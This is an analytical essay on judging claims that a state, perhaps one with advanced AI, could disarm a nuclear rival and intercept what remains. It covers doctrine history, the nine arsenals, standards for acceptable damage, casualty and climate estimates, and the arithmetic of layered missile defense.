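# Could Any State Escape Nuclear Retaliation? How to Judge Claims of Near-Perfect Damage Limitation

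## The claim and the forces it would have to defeat

Damage limitation means reducing the harm that a rival's nuclear weapons can do to one's own country. A state can pursue it by destroying those weapons before launch, intercepting them in flight, or both. Most writing on the subject concerns partial success, in which a country still suffers terribly but loses fewer people.

A much stronger claim appears from time to time, lately in arguments about what a state with far better artificial intelligence than its rivals could do. The claim is that the state could find and destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, shoot down the few that were launched, and suffer almost no damage. If both governments believed this, the stronger state could coerce its rival without attacking, because the rival could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Such a state would have near-perfect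 damage limitation, which here means that its leader could be confident that no more than a stated, very small number of warheads would arrive. The confidence matters as much as the number, because a leader who thinks that probably nothing would get through, but cannot rule out fifty warheads, still has strong reason to hold back.

### Damage limitation as policy

A counterforce attack targets a rival's nuclear weapons and the means of launching them rather than its cities. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive a first attack. When two states each have a second strike large enough to wreck the other, neither gains by attacking first. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. It is a situation more than a policy, and either side can try to escape it. Damage limitation is the attempt to escape it, or at least to make a nuclear war less destructive.

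Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, made damage limitation part of American nuclear planning. In a 1962 speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, he said that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at the enemy's forces and spare its people as far as it could. By the mid-1960s his department was judging new weapons against two separate goals: damage limitation and assured destruction, the ability to ruin the Soviet Union even after absorbing its attack. McNamara came to favor assured destruction, arguing that the Soviets could add missiles for less than Americans would have to spend on stopping them. The missile defense he announced in September 1967 was a thin one, meant to stop the small force he expected China to build.

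The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 put much the same reasoning into law. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to defend no more than two sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Neither could defend its whole territory. The treaty did not limit counterforce, though, and through the 1970s and 1980s both sides gave their missiles more warheads and better accuracy, which an attack on missile silos needs. In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a nationwide shield of the kind the treaty barred the United States from deploying.

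President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The United States then placed interceptors in Alaska and California, eventually 44 in all, to stop a handful of missiles from a state like North Korea. Successive administrations said the country relied on deterrence against Russia and China. US targeting policy continued to include counterforce throughout these years, and the Obama administration's 2013 guidance explicitly required it.

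On January 27, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "The Iron Dome for America", that expanded the goal of US missile defense to include stopping Russian and Chinese missiles as well as those of smaller adversaries. The order calls for interceptors in orbit and ways to defeat missiles before launch, and the resulting program is now called Golden Dome. The order is good evidence that the US government is interested in both halves of damage limitation against its strongest rivals, but it is not evidence that the engineering and the budget allow it.

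*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) traces part of Russia's nuclear modernization to its leaders' conviction, held since long before 2025, that US missile defense will one day put Russian retaliation at risk.

### What a first strike would have to find

Nuclear states keep their long-range weapons on land, at sea or in the air, and the larger powers use all three. Each kind of force survives by different means, so an attacker needs a different method against each.

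The older way to base missiles on land is in silos, hardened underground shafts that each hold one missile. Silos do not move and satellites can see them, so the attacker knows where to aim. The concrete protects the missile, as does the chance that its owner will fire it before the attack lands. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia's silo and submarine missiles stand ready to launch within minutes, which makes launch on warning (firing when sensors detect an incoming attack) at least possible. Many missiles carry several warheads that separate and fly to different aim points (MIRVs), which makes their silos attractive targets. Russia's heaviest missile, the Voevoda, can carry ten, so an attacker who uses one or two warheads on its silo may destroy ten. The United States has reduced its 400 silo missiles to one warhead each, which makes them less attractive targets.

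The other method on land is the mobile launcher, a vehicle that carries and fires a long-range missile and that its crew can disperse and hide. A launcher on patrol has little armor. It is protected because the attacker doesn't know where it is, and it loses that protection in its garrison. Russian launchers don't always fit this division between patrol and garrison. Satellite images show some mobile missile brigades parked on temporary concrete, with support vehicles under camouflage nets, during prolonged construction of their garrisons.

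Ballistic-missile submarines hide at sea, and each carries many warheads on long-range missiles. A Russian Borei-class boat has 16 missiles, which would give it 64 warheads if each missile carries four, as Kristensen and colleagues think likely. Britain's single patrolling submarine carries about 40. An attacker that misses one boat can therefore face dozens of warheads even if it destroys everything else. Submarines in port are easy targets, so the number at sea on an ordinary day matters far more than the size of the fleet.

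Bombers are the most vulnerable of the three. They are slow to get away, their bases are well known, and neither Russia nor the United States normally keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian air bases with drones and destroyed seven Tu-95 bombers, roughly a tenth of Russia's heavy bomber fleet. The attack was conventional and came as a complete surprise, and the aircraft were in the open, yet most of the fleet survived. Russia then moved many of its Tu-95s to a base in the Far East and scattered its other heavy bombers. A month before the Ukrainian attack, India had struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, which shows that counterforce targets can come under fire even when the attacker isn't trying to disarm its rival.

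Having several kinds of force also makes each of them safer. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent*, published by an advocacy institute that wants a larger US arsenal, argues that without land missiles an enemy might be tempted to destroy American bombers and the submarines in harbor with relatively few weapons. With 400 silos spread across the Great Plains, the enemy would have to use hundreds. The argument is sound for bombers and submarines in harbor, but submarines already at sea would survive either way. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*, eight to 10 of the 14 US submarines are on patrol at any time.

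### The nine arsenals

The figures below are for January 2026 and come mostly from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). "Deployed" warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The rest of each stockpile is in storage and would need some preparation before use. The figures exclude retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

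| State | Warheads in stockpile (deployed) | Land-based launchers | Aircraft with a nuclear role | Missile submarines in the fleet | Normally at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 (1,796) | 324 long-range, in silos and on mobile launchers | About 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft | 13 | No reliable public count |
| United States | 3,700 (1,770) | 400 silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters | 14 | 8 to 10 |
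| China | 620 (about 34) | 343 silo and 132 mobile long-range; 300 intermediate-range, about a third of them nuclear | 20 bombers | 6 | Perhaps one, not always |
| France | 290 (280) | None | 50 fighters | 4 | At least one |
| United Kingdom | 225 (120) | None | None of its own | 4 | One |
| India | 190 (about 12) | 88, short to intermediate range | 48 | 4 launched, 3 possibly operational | Occasionally one |
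| Pakistan | 170 (0) | 126, short to medium range | 36 | None | None |
| Israel | 90 (0) | 50, medium to intermediate range | 50 | 5 diesel-electric, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | Unknown |
| North Korea | About 60 (0) | Many types up to intercontinental range; numbers uncertain | None known | None operational | None |

Governments guard their true warhead counts closely, and *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, with figures updated for 2026) warns that its estimates for several states are highly uncertain, though the US figure rests on a declassified count. Past forecasts are also a reason for caution. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020,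 but in 2020 the Pentagon put the stockpile in the low 200s. Even now the researchers can match the Pentagon's figure of over 600 only by assigning as many as 160 warheads to China's new silos. An attacker would have better intelligence than they do but would also need far greater accuracy, because underestimating a stockpile of 600 by 5 percent would mean overlooking 30 warheads.

China also shows why alert levels matter. Nearly all of its warheads are stored apart from their launchers. Kristensen and colleagues think it unlikely that Xi Jinping, who has been purging his missile force's commanders, would hand warheads to the military in normal times. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore face a very different target from an attack in the second week of a crisis, when Beijing might have armed its missiles and sent its mobile launchers into the countryside. The evidence on its submarines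 is thin. SIPRI's chapter describes near-continuous patrols, the Chinese survey calls them intermittent, and US officials have said only in private that the boats carry nuclear warheads.

Range also determines which countries a warhead threatens. About 480 of China's 620 warheads are for missiles that fly 10,000 kilometers or more, based on a sum of SIPRI's entries. Another hundred are for the DF-26, an intermediate-range missile that threatens Guam and US allies in Asia but cannot reach the American mainland. Damage limitation usually means limiting damage to one's own country. Even if the United States protected itself perfectly, it might still have to weigh the loss of Tokyo or Seoul, so anyone who leaves allies out of a claim should state that openly.

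### The phases of flight

Whatever survives the first strike has to get through the defenses. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and engineers divide the flight into phases according to what the missile is doing.

In the boost phase, a missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, with solid-fuel missiles generally at the shorter end. Satellites can spot the bright exhaust from great distances, and the warheads are still together on one large, fragile rocket, so an interceptor that hits it stops them all. But it is hard for an interceptor to arrive in time, because the launch usually takes place deep inside the rival's territory.

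The midcourse phase begins when the engines stop and lasts around 20 minutes. The missile's upper section releases its warheads, often with decoys, and they all coast through space on ballistic paths. Analysts believe that ten of the 14 slots in the Voevoda's upper section hold warheads and the other four hold decoys. The defender has the most time in this phase but also the most objects to examine, because with no air to slow them, a light balloon and a heavy warhead travel together.

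The terminal phase starts when the warheads re-enter the atmosphere and lasts about a minute or less. Air drag strips away the lighter decoys, but by then a warhead is moving at around seven kilometers a second, and an interceptor can protect only the area close to its base.

Shorter routes leave less time. A submarine that fires from near an enemy's coast can put warheads on target in 10 to 15 minutes, and missiles between India and Pakistan would take even less time. Some weapons don't follow this timetable. Bombers and cruise missiles take hours and stay in the atmosphere, so a defense against ballistic missiles doesn't stop them. Twelve of Russia's silo missiles carry a glide vehicle called Avangard. After a rocket boosts it to speed, Avangard maneuvers toward its target at a lower altitude than an ordinary warhead in midcourse.

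### The order of the checks

A claim of near-perfect damage limitation is best judged in steps, because a failure at an early step can make the later ones unnecessary. The analyst should first set the standard of success, which is how many warheads could arrive before the attacker's leader would call the result a failure, and how sure that leader must be beforehand. The next step is to calculate how many warheads would get through several imperfect layers, where a layer is any stage at which the defender can stop warheads. The analyst can then examine each layer, starting with attacks on silos, mobile launchers and submarines, followed by interception in space, on re-entry and from orbit. The analysis should also allow for the rival's response, since the rival can see much of this being built and has years to react. The whole chain should then be tested on real pairs of states, because a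 method that works against North Korea's 60 warheads may be useless against Russia's 1,796 deployed ones. Advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed human experts across research, engineering and analysis, should come last, when the analyst can ask which step it would change and by how much.

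## How many arriving warheads count as failure

Analysts who agree on every engineering estimate can still disagree about whether a state has escaped retaliation, because they differ over how many arriving warheads its leader would tolerate. Published thresholds range from zero to more than a hundred.

A usable standard also states how sure the leader must be, for example 95 percent sure that no more than five warheads will arrive. The average number of arriving warheads is a poor substitute, because a single surviving submarine can deliver many. If an attacker can stop everything except one submarine with 64 warheads, and has a 90 percent chance of sinking it before it fires, the average is about six, but the leader would face a 90 percent chance of no warheads arriving and a 10 percent chance of 64.

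### The assured-destruction criteria

The best-known numbers come from McNamara's Pentagon, which quantified assured destruction, the damage that American retaliation should threaten. According to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), McNamara first set the requirement at killing 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroying two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later settled on 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

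Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who worked in the Pentagon office that did the calculations, published them in 1971. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarizes the results. If 100 one-megaton warheads (each equal to a million tons of TNT) reached the Soviet Union, they would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The second hundred would add much less damage than the first because the first would already have hit the most valuable targets. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara estimated that 400 warheads would kill over a third of the population.

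These criteria give a strange result when used to judge an attacker's success. If the Soviet Union had held American retaliation to 100 one-megaton warheads, 37 million of its people would have died, but its losses would have stayed under McNamara's 20 percent line and it would have counted as escaping assured destruction. It is hard to believe that any Soviet leader would have called that success. McNamara had chosen an amount of damage that was plainly enough to deter, partly to cap spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* quotes William Kaufmann, one of his advisers, calling the policy primarily a device "to try to fend off the Air Force," which by McGeorge Bundy's account wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000 missiles. The least damage that would deter may be far smaller than the amount McNamara chose.

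### Bundy and Kahn

Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in a 1969 *Foreign Affairs* essay that analysts who spoke of "acceptable" losses in the tens of millions lived in an unreal world. A real political leader, he wrote, would recognize in advance that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities was "a catastrophic blunder." Bundy thought ten bombs on ten cities would be an unprecedented disaster and a hundred would be unthinkable.

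Bundy kept to this view. In a 1978 talk at Harvard he called analysts who set acceptable levels of loss "inhuman," according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*. In 1993 he wrote with Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the physicist Sidney Drell that the possibility of even a few detonations in populated areas was ample deterrence. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), a think tank, quotes that passage as an example of misplaced confidence.

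Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, took the opposite view. Kahn (1959) wrote in *How Many Can Be Saved* that a thermonuclear war would be a catastrophe, in some ways an unprecedented one, but a limited one. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* includes a table of postwar conditions that runs from two million American dead, with recovery in a year, to 160 million dead, with recovery in a century. Kahn thought a country that lost two million people was in a very different position from one that lost 20 million, and that shelters, evacuation plans and counterforce weapons were worth buying if they made that difference. He also wrote that when he asked Americans how many deaths they would accept to honor the commitment to defend Europe, most answers, after some discussion, fell between 10 and 60 million. People who answer such a question in a seminar have nothing at stake, so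 their answers are weak evidence of what a president would do.

Bundy mainly asked whether a sane leader would start a nuclear war, while Kahn also asked what a country should do if one came anyway. Their answers are partly compatible, since someone can think that no government would choose to lose a city and still prefer losing ten cities to losing a hundred. Kahn also set a strict standard for coercion. He held that a nuclear threat is credible only if the state making it is willing to accept retaliation, so its credibility depends on how much harm the enemy can do.

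Boyd (2016) makes a more recent case for Bundy's position in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, inferring what governments want from what they do, as economists infer people's preferences from their purchases. The United States has installed radiation detectors at hundreds of foreign border crossings and airports, sought missile defenses against states with a handful of missiles, and invaded Iraq partly out of fear that it would build a bomb. Boyd infers that American leaders regard a single detonation in an American city as intolerable, and that any state able to cause one may be able to deter them.

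Boyd considers it implausible that leaders would accept more risk when more is at stake, but he dismisses this objection too quickly. A president choosing in peacetime compares a strike with peace, in which no warheads arrive, while one who is convinced that hundreds of warheads are about to launch compares it with losing most of the country. The same person could reasonably refuse to risk one city in the first case and accept the loss of ten in the second.

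### Deaths from one warhead and from dozens

The two wartime bombings show how much local conditions affect the death toll. *Nuclear Deterrence*, a set of university lecture notes, puts the deaths at about 140,000 from the 15-kiloton bomb at Hiroshima and about 74,000 from the 21-kiloton bomb at Nagasaki, and attributes the lower toll to Nagasaki's hills. Most long-range warheads today have yields between about 100 and 800 kilotons.

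*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, estimated that a one-megaton airburst over Detroit would kill 470,000 people and injure 630,000, assuming a clear night, no warning and most people at home. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that a 100-kiloton warhead would kill about 580,000 people in New York. Boyd cites a widely used estimate that a terrorist's 10-kiloton bomb could kill up to 500,000 there.

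These three weapons differ in yield by a factor of 100, yet the death tolls are close. The toll also depends heavily on population density, the time of day, the height of the burst and whether the analyst counts fallout and fire. Most official estimates have left fire out. The sociologist Lynn Eden, whose scenario of a detonation at the Pentagon is on the National Security Archive's website, argues that military planners concentrated on blast because they found it easier to predict, and that mass fires would often destroy a much larger area than blast would. A reasonable estimate for a single warhead arriving at a big city is several hundred thousand deaths, and a million or more is possible with the larger yields.

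The most useful estimate for dozens of warheads comes from a 1998 study of accidental launch in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by the physician Lachlan Forrow and colleagues. They assumed that 48 warheads of 100 kilotons each, from one Russian submarine, hit eight American urban areas, with eight of the warheads hitting New York. Firestorms alone would kill about 6.8 million people, 3.2 million of them in New York, and fallout would add to the total. OTA studied an attack on American oil refineries by ten Soviet missiles carrying 80 one-megaton warheads. Although aimed at industry, the attack would kill about five million people and destroy around two-thirds of the country's refining capacity.

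Killing a larger share of the population takes more warheads. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, tested McNamara's criterion against modern population data. It calculated that about 50 warheads of 475 kilotons could threaten a quarter of Russia's people, while threatening a quarter of Americans would take roughly 125.

All of these figures count early deaths. OTA declined to give a best estimate of total deaths because survivors' prospects would depend on food and medical supplies and on how fast they could adapt to a society that no longer worked. A standard that counts only people killed in the first weeks will therefore understate the harm of losing 50 cities.

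### Harm from the attacker's own strike

An attacker could suffer badly even if no enemy warhead arrived. Its own nuclear explosions would start fires, and if enough soot rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could dim sunlight for years and shrink harvests around the world.

Owen Brian Toon and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-size weapons, all aimed at city centers, could send up to five million tons of soot into the atmosphere. Climate modelers working with them calculated that this much soot would cool the planet's surface by about 1.25 degrees Celsius for several years. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that it would also cut world calorie production by about 7 percent. They associated 150 million tons of soot with a war between the United States and Russia that used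 4,400 warheads. That amount would cut production by about 90 percent within a few years, and more than five billion people could starve if countries stopped trading food.

Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory disputed the early steps in this chain. They simulated the fires for the same 100-weapon war and got 3.7 million tons of soot, not far from Toon's figure, but nearly all of it stayed at altitudes where weather would soon remove it. The cooling was much smaller, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the Los Alamos team had modeled a lightly built suburb with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. In 2020 a group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the result depends heavily on the amount of fuel per acre, and that only dense cities could produce effects close to Toon's.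 The US National Academies reviewed the research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) and found large uncertainties at each step, from how much would burn to how farmers and markets would cope.

None of these scenarios is a disarming strike. Both the 100-weapon and the 4,400-warhead cases assume burning cities, whereas most missile silos stand among farmland, grassland and forest, which hold far less fuel than a city center. An attack on silos alone would probably produce much less soot per warhead than Xia and colleagues assumed. But submarine bases, bomber fields and command posts are often closer to towns, so a strike that included them all might burn many urban areas. Greater accuracy also reduces some of the harm, because accurate warheads can destroy hardened targets with airbursts, which create little or no fallout (Press 2023, *Deterrence and Arms Control in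 an Era of Rapid Technological Change*). Airbursts can still start fires.

Published estimates of climate damage range from slight to disastrous, and the low end is more likely for a strike that avoids cities. But an attacker has to be confident before it acts, and no government could now be confident that a strike on several hundred targets would not damage its own harvests.

### Whether a few survivors are enough to deter

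The political scientist Robert Jervis made the classic argument that very few arriving warheads are enough to count as failure, most fully in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). In earlier wars a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could devastate the enemy's homeland, but with nuclear weapons the losing side can still ruin the winner. Jervis argued that leaders now know this before a war starts, unlike the leaders of 1914, who did not know what was coming. Even a modest chance that a few warheads will arrive therefore makes them cautious, and in his view an advantage in numbers has little political use. The caution of American leaders in 1961 and 1962, when Soviet long-range forces were small, supports his argument.

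Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, the leading academic writers on the return of counterforce, doubt that the possible loss of one city will always deter. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) and earlier work, they argue that history gives this view little support. Both world wars began when at least one government took a more dangerous gamble. Press adds that deterrence has to work in the worst circumstances, against an enraged or desperate enemy in the middle of a war. He also notes that almost every nuclear state has rejected minimal forces. China was the exception for years, but it is now building a larger force that can survive attack.

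Boyd objects that Lieber and Press have to go back seven decades for historical examples. Jervis makes a better objection, that the governments that gambled in 1914 and 1939 did not expect to lose whole cities in an afternoon. The evidence from force sizes is also mixed, because domestic politics and rivalry between military services have enlarged arsenals too. Bundy said that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles as a number Congress would find acceptably large, and that McNamara could not have shown it was strategically necessary.

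Strategists in countries with small arsenals often agree with Jervis. Boyd quotes the Chinese general Pan Zhenqiang, who thought that a devastating counterattack on one or two big American cities would make an attacker pause, and the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam, who considered one bomb on one city unacceptable. Two other Indian writers put the number of cities needed to deter China at three and five. All of these writers were explaining why their own countries' modest forces were sufficient, which they had reason to want to believe.

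Part of the older dispute disappears once the standard counts only warheads that arrive. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, written at RAND in the late 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter criticized the journalist Richard Rovere for claiming that ten hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter Moscow. His main objection was that they would probably never reach their targets. But he also suggested that shelters could keep the damage from ten delivered bombs within tolerable limits, which puts him closer to Kahn than to Bundy. A year later, in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) asked whether guaranteeing the Soviet Union "only small damage" would be enough, and gave ten million dead as their example.

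The strictest standard, no arriving warheads, is hard to meet because retaliation need not be immediate or come by missile. Boyd points out that a state whose missiles are gone could assemble a crude nuclear weapon from leftover material and send it by boat months later. He puts China's weapons-grade plutonium at about 1.8 tons. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so China has enough for about 225. The victim might well hold back for fear of annihilation, and the attacker would search every ship, but a leader who required that no warheads arrive could not ignore the possibility.

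The standard should depend on what the claim is meant to prove. To coerce a nuclear rival in peacetime, a leader must be willing to start a war the country could have avoided, so the limit should be zero arriving warheads, or at most a few. Keeping the number under a hundred could save tens of millions of lives in a war that had already started, and against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads it would require stopping more than 94 percent of them. But the rival could still kill millions of people, so this doesn't amount to near-perfect damage limitation.

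| Standard | Harm to the attacker if the limit is only just met | Who would accept it as success |
|---|---|---|
| None arrive | No deaths from missiles or bombers; soot and a later smuggled weapon remain possible | Bundy; Boyd, if the rival also lost the means to build and deliver a weapon later |
| Fewer than ten arrive | From several hundred thousand to several million dead | Wohlstetter, given good shelters; a leader convinced that a much larger attack was coming |
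| Fewer than a hundred arrive | Five to seven million dead in the 48- and 80-warhead studies; tens of millions if large warheads hit cities | Kahn, as far better than a full attack; anyone who applied McNamara's percentages literally |

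## Calculating what gets through several imperfect layers

Once a leader has set a limit on arriving warheads and decided how sure to be of staying within it, calculating how well the first strike and the defenses must perform together takes little more than multiplication. The requirements are demanding even when every layer works as its designers hope.

### Leakage through successive layers

Leakage is the share of warheads that gets past a layer. Suppose a first strike destroys 90 percent of a rival's warheads, interceptors in space stop half of those launched, and interceptors near the targets stop 80 percent of the rest. The three leakages are 10, 50 and 20 percent, which multiply to a combined leakage of 1 percent. If the rival starts with N warheads and the combined leakage is q, the expected number of arrivals is N × q, or ten out of 1,000 in this example. This is the average over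 many imagined repetitions of the same war, and the number in any single war could be higher or lower.

A leader who wants no arrivals at all needs a second formula. A warhead that arrives with probability q fails to arrive with probability 1 − q. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that all N of them fail is

chance of no arrivals = (1 − q)^N

With 1,000 warheads and 1 percent leakage, the chance that none arrives is about one in 23,000. Cutting leakage to 0.1 percent, so that one warhead arrives on average, raises that chance only to 37 percent. A 90 percent chance that none arrives requires leakage of about 0.01 percent, so the layers together must be 99.99 percent effective. Against 50 warheads, 99.8 percent would be enough. The leakage allowed under this 90 percent standard is always close to 0.105 divided by the number of warheads, so if a rival has ten times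 as many warheads, the attacker must cut leakage to a tenth. Against Russia's 1,796 deployed warheads, the layers would have to be 99.994 percent effective.

Tolerating a few arrivals relaxes the requirement considerably. A leader who must be 95 percent sure that no more than five of 1,000 warheads arrive needs layers that together stop about 99.7 percent of them. An average of 2.6 would then arrive, about half the limit, which leaves room for bad luck.

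In *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999), Dean Wilkening, then at Stanford University, applied the same formula to interceptors. He required the defense to stop every warhead with a stated probability, a criterion he called very stringent. The Pentagon's goal for a national defense at the time was "95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of the incoming attack," which Wilkening took to mean a 95 percent chance that at most one of 20 warheads would get through. He calculated that a defense that just met this goal would have only about a two-in-three chance of stopping all 20.

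### An illustrative attack on 1,000 warheads

A hypothetical rival keeps 600 warheads in silos, 200 on mobile launchers and 50 on each of four submarines at sea. The attacker destroys 95 percent of the silo warheads and 80 percent of the mobile ones, and has an 80 percent chance of sinking each submarine before it fires. The first layer of missile defense then stops 50 percent of the warheads that reach it, and the second stops 80 percent. The round numbers keep the arithmetic simple, and no state has shown that it can achieve all of these success rates.

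| Force | Warheads | Expected to survive the first strike | Expected to pass a layer that stops 50% | Expected to pass a further layer that stops 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 600 | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| Mobile launchers | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Submarines | 200 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 55 | 11 |

Together, the layers stop 98.9 percent of the warheads, but 11 still arrive on average, enough to kill millions of people if they hit large cities. The chance that none arrives is about one in 2,800. Silos hold 60 percent of the warheads but account for only three of the 11 arrivals, so an attacker who destroyed every silo would still face eight on average.

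Each submarine sinks or survives with all 50 of its warheads, so the average of 11 conceals several quite different outcomes.

| Submarines that survive | Chance | Warheads that survive on all forces | Average number that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 70 | 7 |
| One | 41% | 120 | 12 |
| Two | 15% | 170 | 17 |
| Three | 2.6% | 220 | 22 |
| Four | 0.2% | 270 | 27 |

The effect is easier to see if the attacker has somehow destroyed every land-based weapon, leaving only the submarines. An average of four warheads would then arrive. If each of the 200 submarine warheads survived or was destroyed independently, the chance of ten or more arriving would be under 1 percent. Because they survive or are destroyed in groups of 50, the chance is about 12 percent. The grouping also raises the chance that nothing arrives from 2 percent to 41 percent, which helps the attacker.

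Real submarines may carry more than 50 warheads. An article on the defense website War on the Rocks assumes that a single Russian boat could launch about 100. Land-based missiles with several warheads have the same effect on a smaller scale.

A Pentagon study, the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Damage Limiting* (1964), combined a first strike with missile defense in much the same way. Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, spent most of a year on the subject, according to his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008). His team compared four ways to protect Americans: fallout shelters, missile defense, bomber defense and attacks on Soviet missiles before launch. Each gave diminishing returns, and a mixture was often cheaper than any one of them alone.

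However many missiles the United States used, its first strike was limited by the Soviet missiles it could not target, either because they were on submarines or because it did not know where they were. The team estimated that keeping 60 percent of American industry intact would cost $11 billion if the Soviet Union had 100 such missiles and $27 billion if it had 250. Allowing for poor Soviet planning, the team thought that at best about 80 percent of Americans would survive, leaving about 42 million dead out of an assumed population of 210 million. The study is a useful guide to how layers combine, but the damage limitation it described was far from near-perfect.

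### Firing several interceptors at each warhead

A defender can make up for mediocre interceptors by firing several at the same warhead. The single-shot kill probability, written k, is the chance that one interceptor destroys its target. If the defender fires n interceptors and each succeeds or fails independently, the warhead gets through only if all of them miss:

chance of destroying the warhead = 1 − (1 − k)^n

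If each interceptor has a 55 percent chance of destroying a warhead, four interceptors all miss with probability 0.45^4, or 4 percent, so the defender destroys the warhead 96 percent of the time. Fifty-five percent is slightly high for the interceptors that now defend the United States. Tests give no basis for expecting more than about 50 percent, according to Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes*.

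Official claims of high effectiveness rely on this formula. In December 2010 General Patrick O'Reilly, the head of the US Missile Defense Agency, told a House subcommittee that the chance of intercepting a single missile fired from Iran was "well in the high 90s," and that an enemy would have to launch more than seven at once before that figure fell. In Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), the physicist George Lewis worked backward from this claim. The United States had 30 interceptors, enough to fire four at each of seven missiles. Four shots give about a 97.5 percent chance of interception if each has a kill probability of about 60 percent.

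O'Reilly's figure was for each missile, and the chance of stopping every missile falls as more are fired. If the defense has a 97.5 percent chance of stopping each of seven missiles, its chance of stopping all seven is only 84 percent. Lewis calculated that keeping the chance of stopping all seven at 97.5 percent would take a kill probability of 75 percent per interceptor with four shots at each missile, or 93 percent with two. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of US missile defense, made a similar calculation in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time* (2017). She assumed a lower kill probability of 40 to 50 percent and found that, with four shots at each of five missiles, at least one missile would get through 28 to 50 percent of the time.

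Firing four interceptors at every warhead is wasteful because the first is often enough. If there is time, the defender can fire, check whether the warhead survived, and fire again only if it did. Analysts call this shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor has a 55 percent kill probability, firing one and then three more if it misses gives the same 96 percent chance of destroying the warhead as a salvo of four, but uses an average of 2.35 interceptors per warhead. Against 20 warheads, the defender would use about 47 interceptors instead of 80.

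C. T. Cunningham of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found a larger saving in *Optimal Allocation and Effectiveness of Midcourse Interceptors in a Layered Defense* (1989). Cunningham considered four warheads aimed at one hardened target, each traveling in a cluster of 100 objects that were mostly decoys. To give the target a 70 percent chance of surviving, the defender needed an average of 28 interceptors if it could not check its results, 13 if it could check once and 11 if it could check twice. Wilkening was less impressed by the method for defending a whole country. The second shot takes time, which shrinks the area each interceptor base can protect, and he estimated the continental United States would need four to nine bases instead of one. The defender must also judge correctly whether the earlier shot worked.

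### Defending only some targets

A defender who is short of interceptors can save more targets by giving up some and concentrating on the rest. Suppose an attacker sends four warheads at each of 100 targets, and the defender has 400 interceptors, each with a 60 percent chance of destroying a warhead. If the defender fires one interceptor at each warhead, a target survives only if all four interceptors defending it succeed, so about 13 targets survive. If the defender abandons 50 targets and fires two interceptors at each warhead heading for the other 50, about 25 survive.

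Concentrating the defense saves more targets, but it also raises the number of warheads that land from 160 to 232. This makes sense for missile silos, because the owner wants some of them to survive and doesn't much care which. It is a worse result for a leader who cannot accept the loss of a single city.

It also depends on what each side knows. The defender must predict where each warhead will land, which Cunningham doubted the sensors planned in 1989 could do. The attacker must not know which targets the defender has chosen to protect. The 1964 study assumed that Soviet planners would know, and would hit undefended cities until a defended one became worth the extra missiles. On that assumption, defending 30 urban areas would raise the share of American industry surviving a 400-missile attack only from 37 to 50 percent.

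### When failures have a common cause

The calculations so far mostly treat failures as independent, as if each interceptor's success depended on a separate coin toss. But one fault or countermeasure can defeat many interceptors or several layers at once. This is called a common-mode failure, and it can matter more than all the ordinary misses combined.

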